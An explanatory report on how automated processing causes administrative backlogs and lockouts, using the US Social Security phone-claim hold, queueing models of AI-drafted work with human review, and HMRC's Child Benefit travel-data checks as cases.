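# How automated systems create administrative backlogs, lockouts and cascading processing failures

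## What does it mean for automation to slow down the organisation that uses it?

Public agencies, insurers, banks and employers handle large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims, requests for medical treatment, payments and payroll changes. Most now use software for part of that work, to check identities, look for signs of fraud, or approve the simple cases and pass the others to staff. They usually do this to save time or money, but sometimes the software slows the organisation down because it creates more work, or more waiting, than it removes.

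The failure takes three forms. A *backlog* is the set of cases that have arrived but are not yet finished, and it grows when cases arrive faster than the organisation completes them. In a *lockout*, a person cannot use a payment, account or service they are entitled to until a person or system restores access. In a *cascading failure*, or cascade, a failure in one part of a process overloads or stops other parts.

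### Social Security's three-day hold

The Social Security Administration (2025), which pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits in the United States, announced on 12 April 2025 that new anti-fraud software would check telephone claims for unusual patterns in the claimant's account. Anyone it flagged would have to prove their identity in person. This replaced a stricter plan, announced in March, to stop taking claims by phone. That month, officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, told the public that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency's actual figure was that 40% of fraud involving changed bank details included a phone call.

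From 14 April, technicians had to wait up to three business days for the software to run before they could continue with phone claims for retirement, survivor and family benefits. Online claims had gone through the same three-day wait since July 2017, according to the Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement for Emergency Paperwork Reduction Act Approval*.

On 9 May Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, sent the commissioner a memo asking to end the hold on phone claims. The agency's acting freedom-of-information officer, Karangelen (2025), later released it. Evangelista wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, that the agency was finishing fewer retirement claims as a result, and that the hold had produced no appreciable results against actual fraud. Press reports shortened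 the first point to a 25% slowdown, but the figure is about timeliness, and Evangelista did not explain how it was calculated.

Nextgov/FCW, citing internal documents, reported in *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* that the software had marked fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 phone claims as potentially fraudulent. The agency had found two with a high probability of fraud; Evangelista counted none in the memo. The hold ended on 17 May, about five weeks after it began, but an official told AARP, in *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone*, that the agency still checked every telephone claim, with narrower criteria.

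The screening may have deterred some fraudsters, and nobody can count the claims they never filed, so two cases in 110,000 do not prove that it was useless. But the agency kept the screening and dropped the hold, so any deterrent effect did not depend on making everyone wait.

### Where the delay came from

A *flag* is an automated mark that holds a case or sends it to a person for checking, and *escalation* means passing a case from an automated system to a person. Escalation was slow under the Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions for Anomalous Claims Identity Proofing Requirement*. Staff mailed a letter to the address on the flagged application and waited 15 days for an answer. A claimant in the United States who called back and confirmed the claim then had 30 days to visit an office. At the office, a technician checked an identity document, faxed a copy into the file,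 recorded the visit and obtained a manager's override before deciding the claim. If the claimant did not answer the letter or did not visit, staff reported a possible violation and closed the claim. People who were housebound or lived too far away could ask for an exception, which a manager had to approve.

For an honest claimant, all of this followed from a *false positive*, a flag on a case with nothing wrong. An entitled person who was flagged was locked out until the office visit, or permanently if the letter went astray and they did not file again. False positives also caused *rework* at the agency, where staff had to spend time on a case again because the first handling was wrong or incomplete.

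Yet the flags cannot account for most of the delay. The software flagged fewer than 1% of the 110,000 claims, or fewer than 1,100. If every flagged claim had taken the full 45 days that the instructions allowed for the letter and the visit, the total would be about 50,000 days of waiting. A three-day hold on all 110,000 claims comes to 330,000 days, nearly all of it for people whose claims the software passed. Even an average hold of one day would come to 110,000 days, more than twice the highest estimate for the flags.

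It is less clear why a hold should reduce *throughput*, the number of cases an organisation completes in a given time. Held claims take up no staff time, and once the first ones come out after three days, as many should leave the hold each day as enter it, so the office should complete as many as before. Part of the drop may have been a start-up effect. Evangelista's memo is dated the twentieth working day of the policy, when three days' worth of claims was still in the hold, and that alone could lower the number of phone claims completed by up to 15%. Any lasting loss would have to come from rework. A technician who might have finished a simple claim soon after the call had to put it aside, come back days later to check for a flag, and work out where they had left off. This may also be why the hold did more harm to phone claims than to online claims, which have to wait for a technician to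 open them anyway.

### Little's law

The link between waiting time and backlog has an exact form. The operations researcher John Little proved it in 1961, and Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short version of the proof. The law is

L = λW

where L is the average number of cases in the system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which cases arrive, and W is the average time a case spends there. In plain words, cases waiting = arrival rate × average wait.

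An office that receives 100 claims a day and finishes each one in five days, on average, will typically have 500 claims open. If a three-day hold is added to every claim, the average wait rises to eight days and the number of open claims to 800, although no more people are applying and no one is working more slowly.

The proof needs only the idea that each day a case spends in the queue adds a day to the total waiting time. Suppose N cases arrive and leave over T days, and together they spend A days waiting. The average number waiting is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average wait is A/N. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average wait cancels N and gives A/T, the average number waiting. This holds even if arrivals are uneven, and in whatever order staff take the cases. Little points out that the law is a tool for measurement, not forecasting. It relates the three averages but does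 not predict what any of them will be next month.

The Social Security hold kept an estimated 15,000 claims from being processed at any moment. It applied to some 110,000 claims over four to five weeks, or about 5,000 per working day, and delayed each by three working days.

The same calculation works for the whole workload. Figures that the commissioner, Bisignano (2025), sent to Senator Elizabeth Warren show 2.6 million retirement and survivor claims received from May to August 2025, or about 21,000 a day, and an average of about 400,000 pending across the four monthly counts. Dividing the pending claims by the number received each day gives an average wait of around 19 days. This is rough, since the agency's counts of claims received, completed and pending do not quite reconcile. Some claims also waited much longer than the average. In mid-May about 140,000, nearly a quarter of those pending,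 were at least 60 days old.

### What else fed the backlog

The 15,000 held claims were a small part of the whole backlog. AARP reports that pending claims rose by about 233,000, from 364,277 in September 2024 to 597,022 in April 2025. The hold was in place for only the last two and a half weeks of that period, and by the estimate above, the held claims made up around 6% of the increase. Rework would add somewhat to that share, but the backlog had been growing since the autumn.

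In the seven months to April 2025, about 276,000 more people filed for retirement benefits than in the same months a year earlier. The agency attributed the backlog mainly to the last and largest group of baby boomers reaching retirement age, and also to the Social Security Fairness Act, a law that raised benefits or extended eligibility for some three million former government workers.

Bill Price, who heads a local branch of the union for front-line staff, called the hold a factor in the backlog but blamed the shortage of employees most. *Capacity*, the hours of staff time available for cases in a given period, had certainly come under strain. In figures for Senator Susan Collins, the Social Security Administration reported 56,645 permanent full-time staff in fiscal year 2024 and 50,801 in 2025. Staff in field offices, where many claims are handled, fell only from 23,845 to 23,610. This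 small drop does not refute the union's explanation, because headcount is a poor measure of capacity when newcomers replace experienced staff. Luhby's *Social Security drops controversial anti-fraud review amid growing claims backlog* reported that the agency was moving about 1,000 people from headquarters and regional offices into field offices and other critical units, and that they would need time to train. A new claims representative typically takes two years to learn the job, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a critical account from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank.

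Delay also reduces capacity by causing *repeat contact*, which is the calls, complaints and duplicate applications from people whose cases are stuck. Staff spend time handling these without completing any cases. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), classed 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 as "failure demand", broadly calls that better service would have made unnecessary. Social Security had a related problem before the hold started. When the agency announced its original plan in March, worried people flooded its phone lines and offices, many wrongly believing that they had to prove their identity to keep receiving payments.

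The recovery also had several causes. Pending claims fell to 487,691 in May and 333,620 in August, by Bisignano's figures, and the share of people who received benefits on time or within two weeks of applying rose from 81% to 87%. The end of the hold does not seem to explain all of the fall in pending claims, since the drop from April to May alone was about 109,000, some seven times what the hold could have contained. Evangelista had also ordered a "sprint" in mid-May, asking staff to clear at least 10% more claims a day, and the figures do not separate its effect from that of ending the hold.

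### The agency's defence

After the story broke, a Social Security Administration spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*) that new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers between 29 March and 26 April. In each case, someone had asked by phone to change the bank account that receives the payments and then failed a security measure. The agency said its fraud checks had saved $19.9 million.

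These numbers are for a different check, which applied to people already receiving benefits who wanted to redirect their payments, not for the three-day hold on new claims. The check addressed a real crime. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) estimates that unauthorised changes made through the national phone line diverted $2.2 million from about 1,197 beneficiaries in the last three months of 2023, and that the agency had still not recovered about $2 million of it by April 2025.

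The $19.9 million figure is harder to accept as it stands. It is about nine times the inspector general's estimate for a full quarter. Some of the gap could reflect a wider set of calls, and the agency reported rising allegations of this fraud since 2023. The agency's main evidence, however, was that up to 72% of the people whose requests it stopped did not try again. Those people could be thieves, but they could also be pensioners who gave up because they could not get through the security step. The case for guarding bank details is still much stronger than the case for holding new claims, so an agency can reasonably keep the check on bank details and drop the one on new claims.

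### A wrong decision and a stalled process

A false positive is a wrong decision about one person that the person can object to and the organisation can correct. The hold on phone claims did a different sort of damage. Offices finished fewer claims, but it is hard to identify a decision that was wrong. Three days is a short time in which to look for identity theft, and asking fewer than one claimant in a hundred to bring a document to an office is not an extreme demand. An auditor who pulled files at random would probably have found little to overturn.

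People whose cases were never in doubt waited with everyone else, and they could not appeal because no one had made a decision about them. Delay and wrongful flagging also need different remedies. A perfectly accurate algorithm would have spared honest claimants the trip to the office, but they would still have waited three days because the hold came before the result. Ending the hold removed the delay but did not help claimants whom the software wrongly flagged.

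Lockouts and backlogs often occur together. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning when it first checked Child Benefit against travel records, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. California froze unemployment claims during the pandemic. People whose payments are stopped by mistake have a reason to call, and the staff who answer have less time for the rest of the queue.

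## Why can faster processing make the queue longer?

An hour of staff time lost to phone calls does much more harm in a busy office than in a quiet one. *Utilisation* is the share of capacity that incoming work uses. An office with 8 hours of staff time and 7.2 hours of incoming work a day runs at 90% utilisation. At 100% or more, the queue grows without limit. Below that, the office keeps up on average, but cases still wait because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others.

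Waits rise steeply as utilisation nears 100% because staff can clear a backlog only in time not needed for new cases. Suppose a busy spell leaves the office a full day behind. At 90% utilisation, it has 48 minutes a day to spare and needs about ten days to catch up. At 98%, it has about ten minutes a day and needs about fifty days, and more busy spells will come before then. For one person whose cases take an hour on average and vary moderately, the average wait is about 40 minutes at 50% utilisation, 5.6 hours at 90% and 31 hours at 98%.

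Any tool that saves staff time lowers utilisation, which usually shortens the queue. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) work out when it does not.

### A quick draft and a slow correction

In the model, cases arrive at random times and wait for a single team. Working by hand, the team does each case from start to finish. With AI, software drafts the decision or document using almost no staff time, and a person checks the draft. The check catches some errors, but the ones it misses come back as rework. Most AI cases therefore take very little staff time, but a few take a lot.

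The average wait is

W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

Here W is the average time a case waits before anyone starts work on it. As in Little's law, λ is the rate at which cases arrive, here per day. C is capacity in staff hours per day, and m is the mean staff time per case, including rework. C − λm is the staff time left over each day, and as it approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

The remaining symbol, q, is the mean square of staff time, which is the average of the squared hours for each case. If every case takes exactly an hour, q is 1. If half the cases take 30 minutes and half take 90, the mean is still one hour but q is 1.25. A few very long cases can raise q a lot while barely changing the mean.

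The formula dates from the early 1930s and can be derived briefly using Little's law. A new case often arrives while the team is working on another one. A longer case takes more time to finish, and a new case is also more likely to arrive during it, so the delay it causes depends on the square of its length. This delay averages λq/2C² days. The new case must also wait for every case already in the queue. By Little's law there are λW of these on average, and each takes an average of m/C days, which adds (λm/C)W. So W = λq/2C² + (λm/C)W, and solving for W gives the formula. Since λm/C is the utilisation, the average wait equals the average delay from the case in progress divided by the share of capacity that is spare.

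### One reviewer, 7.2 cases a day

In a hypothetical office, one reviewer works 8 hours and receives 7.2 cases a day. By hand, a case takes an hour on average, with a mean square of 1.25. With AI, the reviewer spends 15 minutes checking each draft, and 10% of cases come back for 6 hours of rework. The mean falls to 0.25 + 0.10 × 6 = 0.85 hours, but the mean square rises to about 3.96 because a tenth of the cases now take 6.25 hours.

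With manual processing, when a new case arrives, there are on average 34 minutes of unfinished work on the desk, and 10% of capacity is spare. Dividing the unfinished work by the spare share gives a wait of 0.70 working days. With AI, the spare share rises to 23.5%, but the unfinished work more than triples, to 107 minutes, so the wait rises to 0.95 days.

The reviewer completes 7.2 cases a day either way and spends about an hour less on them. Anyone who tracks only throughput or average handling time will see no change or an improvement, even though the number of cases waiting rises from about five to about seven.

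The result depends on how busy the office is:

| Cases per day | Utilisation by hand | Wait by hand (days) | Utilisation with AI | Wait with AI (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.08 | 43% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.23 | 64% | 0.51 |
| 7.2 | 90% | 0.70 | 77% | 0.95 |
| 7.84 | 98% | 3.8 | 83% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 113% | grows without limit | 96% | 6.4 |

The wait is the same with or without the AI at about 7.5 cases a day. The AI lengthens the wait when there are fewer cases than that, and shortens it when there are more, because the time saved then outweighs the occasional long case. So in this model AI helps most in an office close to overload, and an office with time to spare may be better off without it.

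In this example, the AI adds at most about two and a half hours to the average wait, but it saves days when the office is near saturation. If uneven case lengths were the only problem, most offices could tolerate it.

The greater danger is misjudging the error rate. If 15% of cases come back instead of 10%, the mean time per case is 1.15 hours, and the 7.2 cases that arrive each day need 8.28 hours of work. The reviewer falls another 17 minutes behind every day, so the backlog grows by about 60 cases every working year, even though 85% of cases still take only 15 minutes. If 5% come back, the wait drops to 0.22 days, less than a third of the wait by hand. A pilot of a hundred cases could easily be too small to distinguish these error rates, especially if it ended before the rework arrived.

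### When AI relieves an overloaded office

An office that already receives more work than it can do needs to bring its daily demand below capacity. Call the staff time for a case by hand H. The staff time for an AI case, A, is the review time plus the expected rework, which is the chance that an error escapes multiplied by the average time to fix it. If a share x of cases goes through the AI, the average case takes (1 − x)H + xA hours, and the queue stops growing only if λ times this average is less than C. Rearranging gives

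x > (λH − C) / (λ(H − A))

The top line is the number of hours the office is short each day, and the bottom line is the number it would save by sending every case through the AI. To cover the shortfall, review plus expected rework must take less time than handling a case by hand, and enough cases must go through the AI for the savings to make up the missing hours.

In the example, review plus rework takes less time on average than the hour needed to process a case by hand, as long as fewer than 12.5% of cases come back. Suppose 10% come back and the office receives 9 cases a day. Processing them all by hand would leave the office one hour short each day. Using the AI for every case would save 1.35 hours, so at least 74% of cases must go through it to stop the queue growing. Above 9.4 cases a day, the queue grows even if every case goes through the AI. Waits can be long even when the queue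 is stable. At 9 cases a day, with every case going through the AI, the average wait is over six days.

This condition depends on how long people take to check and repair an AI's draft, not on how quickly the AI produces it, and the available measurements suggest that checking is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from professional jobs, experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this with 404 minutes to do the task by hand. At that rate, even a perfect model could make the work at most 3.6 times faster. Once experts also redid the outputs that fell short, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models fail less often, which reduces the time spent redoing work but not the time spent reviewing it. The comparison slightly understates the AI's benefit, because *GDPval* did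 not count the time that people spend reviewing each other's work.

Evidence from real casework is less complete. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers with summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, and that a sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. But technical specialists had checked every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving doesn't count their time, so if they needed longer than that per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. A full rollout without the specialists would save their time but would put the faulty summaries in front of decision-makers. The pilots were also small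 and relied on staff logging their own times.

### Why busy reviewers check less

In the example so far, the reviewer spends 15 minutes on every draft. In practice, reviewers check drafts that seem doubtful more carefully, and Bartolucci and Vivo ask how much checking makes sense when others are waiting.

Suppose that after a quick look the reviewer puts the chance of an error at π. An error that escapes costs K. Checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ (kappa), so the first moments of checking are worth κKπ per hour. They also hold up everyone in the queue, at a cost of θ (theta) per hour. Checking is worthwhile only if κKπ is greater than θ, or

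π > θ / (κK)

If a draft's risk is below this threshold, the reviewer passes it unread. Otherwise, the reviewer checks it until the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold, so more drafts go through unread and the others get less attention.

In a numerical example by Bartolucci and Vivo, cases arrive at the same rate but more of the drafts are risky. Checking and rework take more time, the queue lengthens, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer now lets through a draft with a 25% chance of an error, which they would have checked before.

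Checking less as the queue grows is rational only if K stays the same, and it may not. When an error comes back to the same reviewer, the rework delays the queue just as checking does. If rework by the same team were the whole cost of an error, θ would appear on both sides and cancel out, and a busy reviewer would have no reason to check less. The result holds only if part of the cost falls on someone else, such as a customer or another department, or if the reviewer ignores future rework. Both are common enough, but an organisation that sees its reviewers skimming should not assume that they are checking the right amount.

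Software companies provide the best field evidence, because their systems record every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

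That is close to what the model predicts, but people may have stopped commenting because an AI reviewer had already done so. The share of changes that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84% over the same period.

Reviewers' accounts suggest that pressure played a part, at least elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. 47% said they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said they did so less often. Most also felt more drained by reviewing, so tiredness may explain the less thorough reviews as much as any deliberate trade-off. The response rate was 9%, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

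In the same survey, 68% said AI had made their own reviewing faster. But those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. That would explain the pattern without AI causing the difficulty.

People may also check less because they trust the software too much. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they really did, the model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when told the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none at the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the experiment shows that too much trust can reduce checking, just as a long queue can.

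### Has the rework arrived?

Rework has not visibly increased at the company that He and colleagues studied, though it should if reviewers are missing more errors. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Output per developer roughly doubled. The changes also got larger, so developers were probably not just splitting their work to meet the target.

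These coarse measures leave out outages and undiscovered faults, and they cover only months. They are still evidence against the simple explanation that AI drafts overwhelm an office with corrections. The strain at this company came from volume, because AI made it easier to produce work that someone else had to review. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, but they did not go through more rounds of revision.

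Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the number of arriving cases is fixed, and list this among the model's limits. The assumption may be reasonable at first for an office that receives claims from the public. It is weaker when the AI produces the cases, or when long waits make people contact the office again.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The formula treats the staff as one pooled team that works on a single case at a time. If the office had ten reviewers and 72 cases a day, each reviewer would have the same load as before, but a six-hour correction would occupy one person while the other nine kept working. By a standard approximation for several staff sharing a queue, the average wait would be about 25 minutes by hand and 20 minutes with AI, so the AI would no longer lengthen it. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend applying the formula to the scarcest group, such as a few senior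 staff who must approve difficult cases. The formula is a reasonable approximation for a group that small, but it overstates the harm for a large pool of interchangeable staff.

The order of work can also change the result. The formula applies when the team takes cases as they come and does any rework together with the first check. Rework may instead come back later as a separate job, with the reviewer always doing new cases first. At 7.2 cases a day, the average wait for a new case then drops to about 0.27 days, compared with 0.70 days by hand, but the tenth of cases that come back wait about another 1.1 days. This order shortens the average wait for new cases by delaying the people whose cases the office got wrong the first time.

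Real cases often come in bursts, such as around deadlines, while the formula assumes they arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the AI's disadvantage worse, but in the worked example their own approximation for uneven arrivals gives the opposite result. If the variance of the gaps between cases is three times what random arrivals would produce, the wait is about 1.8 days by hand and 1.3 days with AI. Bursts lengthen both waits, but they add more to the wait by hand because that office has less spare time in this example.

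Errors may also come in bursts, which would make the AI's queue longer than the formula predicts. The formula treats each error as independent of the last, but a software fault can spoil every case of a certain type, and the rework then arrives all at once.

The benefit depends heavily on error rates, which also change as models improve. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated software teams that mix people with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Across 432 scenarios, errors that reached customers were the largest cost. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone, while weaker agents gave no consistent advantage. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, but they fit the worked example, where the AI helps the office if 5% of cases come back and harms it if 15%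 do.

The office that works by hand also makes mistakes, so the comparison is fair only if the hour per case includes the time to correct them. In British asylum casework, 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had significant or "fail" errors, according to a National Audit Office passage reproduced by EIN, an immigration-law information service. An AI that let through errors in 10% of cases might be better than that.

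Finally, the cases in the model are all alike, so each extra case sent through the AI moves the average wait in the same direction, and the office should send either all of them or none. Real cases differ, and an organisation can pick out the easy ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes software that reviews low-risk code changes so they don't have to wait for a person. Across more than 535,000 changes, the median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Part of that difference must come from selecting easy changes, which people would also have reviewed faster. But the software also took those changes out of the human queue, which leaves reviewers more time for the difficult ones.

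### Rework on someone else's desk

An estimate of whether faster processing will shorten the queue is only as reliable as the count of rework it uses. If another team or the public has to deal with errors that the first office missed, that office looks faster than the whole process is. This risk exists in veterans' benefits claims and in any process with a separate appeals stage.

British asylum decisions show how large the effect can be, although the speed-up involved no AI and came mainly from more caseworkers and simpler procedures. *The UK's asylum backlog* (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026) reports that the Home Office made about 108,000 first decisions in 2025, 63% more than in 2024. The queue for a first decision shrank by about 42,000 cases, or 46%. In the same year almost 63,000 people appealed and the tribunal decided 26,000 appeals, so the queue there grew by about 37,000, to 80,000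 at the end of the year. By August 2026 the average wait for a judge's decision was 67 weeks, according to the government's announcement *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals*.

Most of those appeals are not strictly rework. The Home Office refused a larger share of claims in 2025, and most refused claimants appeal, whether or not the decision was sound. Judges allowed 39% of the appeals they decided on their merits. Some of the refusals they overturned may still have been correct when they were made, because a long wait can strengthen a person's case to stay.

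Still, some evidence suggests that haste played a part. The share of decisions that met the Home Office's own quality standards fell from 76% to 52% in the two years to 2023/24, when it was clearing its backlog fastest. The National Audit Office concluded in *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) that faster processing had sometimes lowered the quality of decisions, and that improvements in one area had "shunted problems elsewhere". It also found that officials in one part of the system had little incentive to reduce work for the other parts.

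## What happens when a fraud check flags more people than staff can clear?

Someone has to settle every flag a fraud check raises. The amount of work depends mostly on how many honest people it flags. When fraud is rare, that number can be large even if the check has a low error rate.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 6.9 million families receive a benefit and 1% of them, or 69,000, are no longer eligible. An automated check catches 90% of the ineligible families and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 62,100 correct flags and 68,310 false positives, so more than half of the flagged families are eligible.

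At half an hour per flag, staff need about 65,000 hours to review all the flags, which is a year's work for about 40 people. They could keep up if the flags arrived evenly over the year. But comparing two databases can produce all the flags at once, and then the average family waits about six months for an answer.

The share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of people who are ineligible, s is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of eligible people it wrongly flags. In the example this comes to 48%. If only one family in a thousand were ineligible, it would drop to 8%, because the same check would find 6,210 ineligible families and still flag 68,931 eligible ones.

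An organisation that wants fewer flags should focus on reducing f. Catching every ineligible family instead of 90% of them would add 6,900 flags, while halving f would remove about 34,000. The organisation can lower f by comparing the flagged names with a second source of data before contacting anyone.

### HMRC's pilot

HMRC had a second source of information when it began looking for parents who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. The benefit cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25, and HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million of this because of fraud and error. After a family's first claim, HMRC may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, so payments to a family that has left the country can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's response.

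In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to report pay and tax, for continuing British wages and dropped another 527. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

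These results are close to the hypothetical example. The travel data wrongly flagged 1,938 people, including those whom the payroll check later cleared. They were just under 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample. The data also correctly flagged 2,245 ineligible claimants, who made up 1.1% of the sample. So 46% of the flags that HMRC looked into were wrong, and the payroll check removed about a quarter of these wrong flags before anyone lost a payment. HMRC did not investigate people without a flag, so the pilot could not show how many ineligible families the travel data missed.

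HMRC's own evaluation found fewer errors. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, put the number of eligible people at 933 of the 3,656. The later count of 1,411 adds 478 people, over one in six of those HMRC had first counted as ineligible. At least some of them won on appeal. *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, reports that appeals overturned around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. Because appeals take time, HMRC planned the wider rollout using an underestimate of the error rate.

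### What changed before the rollout

By the time the rollout began in August 2025, HMRC had moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that had just closed, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for newcomers. The check takes judgement, since a payment may be a pension, an employer may operate abroad, and a company director can be on the payroll without living in the country. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and nobody formally assessed its risks.

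The staff at the workshop moved the check on purpose, although Tomlinson's answer described it as "inadvertently omitted". HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the staff had wrongly judged that the move would make no material difference.

The move saved time for the few experienced staff but created more work elsewhere. An eligible person's case, which an experienced officer could have cleared by checking a payroll record, now became an open enquiry that required staff to send a letter, answer calls and read documents.

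HMRC also made the documents longer after finding in the pilot that it needed more information about people who might still be eligible under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's exit from the European Union. It wrote a 14-page letter with over 70 questions and sent it to everyone whose flagged trip was to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes this was most of the people it contacted. The questions covered the claimant, the partner and the child, and claimants also had to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. HMRC had not tested the letter or asked its own customer service specialists about it.

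The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office looked for absences in the previous five years, rather than the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC found out only after the rollout had started, because the Home Office was matching claimants at about the same rate as before. With the longer window, HMRC could ask a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

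The travel data also had gaps that HMRC knew about. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. The data covered only flights, so the return leg was missing if someone came home by ferry or train. A family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin also seemed never to have returned, because they re-entered the UK across a land border.

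HMRC stopped payments to 826 people in Northern Ireland, of whom 744, or 90%, were eligible, according to a letter from Marks (2026) to the Treasury Committee. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if 90% of those flags were also wrong, about 126 would have been false positives, compared with about 65 at the pilot's overall error rate. A breakdown of the results by region would have shown a gap that large.

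HMRC had rated the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", according to internal documents in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

### From 300 enquiries a week to 5,000

HMRC began by opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week. It started to increase the number in mid-September, reaching a peak of 5,240 in the week of 20 October. It opened 23,794 enquiries in all, and immediately stopped each claimant's payments without waiting for an answer.

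Judging by the National Audit Office's weekly figures, HMRC had closed only about 240 of its first 2,000 enquiries when the increase began. Over the next six weeks it opened about 21,400 more and closed about 1,400. Staff had not necessarily fallen behind, because claimants had a month to reply and many enquiries could not have closed sooner. But the delay meant that HMRC was sending thousands of letters a week before it knew how much work the replies to the first few hundred would create.

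Phone calls gave an earlier sign, rising from 132 handled by HMRC about the scheme in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. By February 2026 the total was over 22,500, nearly one for every enquiry. Weekly calls also grew faster than the caseload, from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% in October and 19% in early November. The last part of that rise is hard to interpret, because by then HMRC was letting people settle their cases by phone.

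HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls increased and the press began to report on families who had never left. It still opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week, and did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month. By then it had about 14,700 other matches that it had not started on, which it postponed until the following year.

### Clearing the backlog by asking for less

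To clear the open enquiries, HMRC brought back a simpler form of the payroll check and trained the temporary staff to do it. By mid-November HMRC had used it to restore payments to 5,327 families. HMRC also allowed people to confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and set up a team to answer their calls.

Judging by the weekly figures, HMRC went from closing about 300 enquiries a week in mid-October to about 2,500, and then 5,000, around the end of October. Most of the families it cleared had their answer by mid-November.

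Much of this speed came from asking for less evidence. The National Audit Office thinks the phone calls probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC says the simpler payroll check worked in the claimant's favour. Some families who had left the country may have had their payments restored. Accepting that risk was probably right in November, with thousands of eligible families waiting, but HMRC could have avoided the choice. It had moved the original check because temporary staff could not do it, then taught them a simpler version within weeks, which it could have done before the rollout.

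HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average, but its published counts allow a rough estimate of seven weeks, from an average enquiry date of around 6 October to the average date when it confirmed eligibility. This assumes that enquiries into eligible families opened at the same times as the others. Seven weeks of benefit for a family with one child is about £190 at 2026–27 rates, which HMRC later paid in arrears. About 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December.

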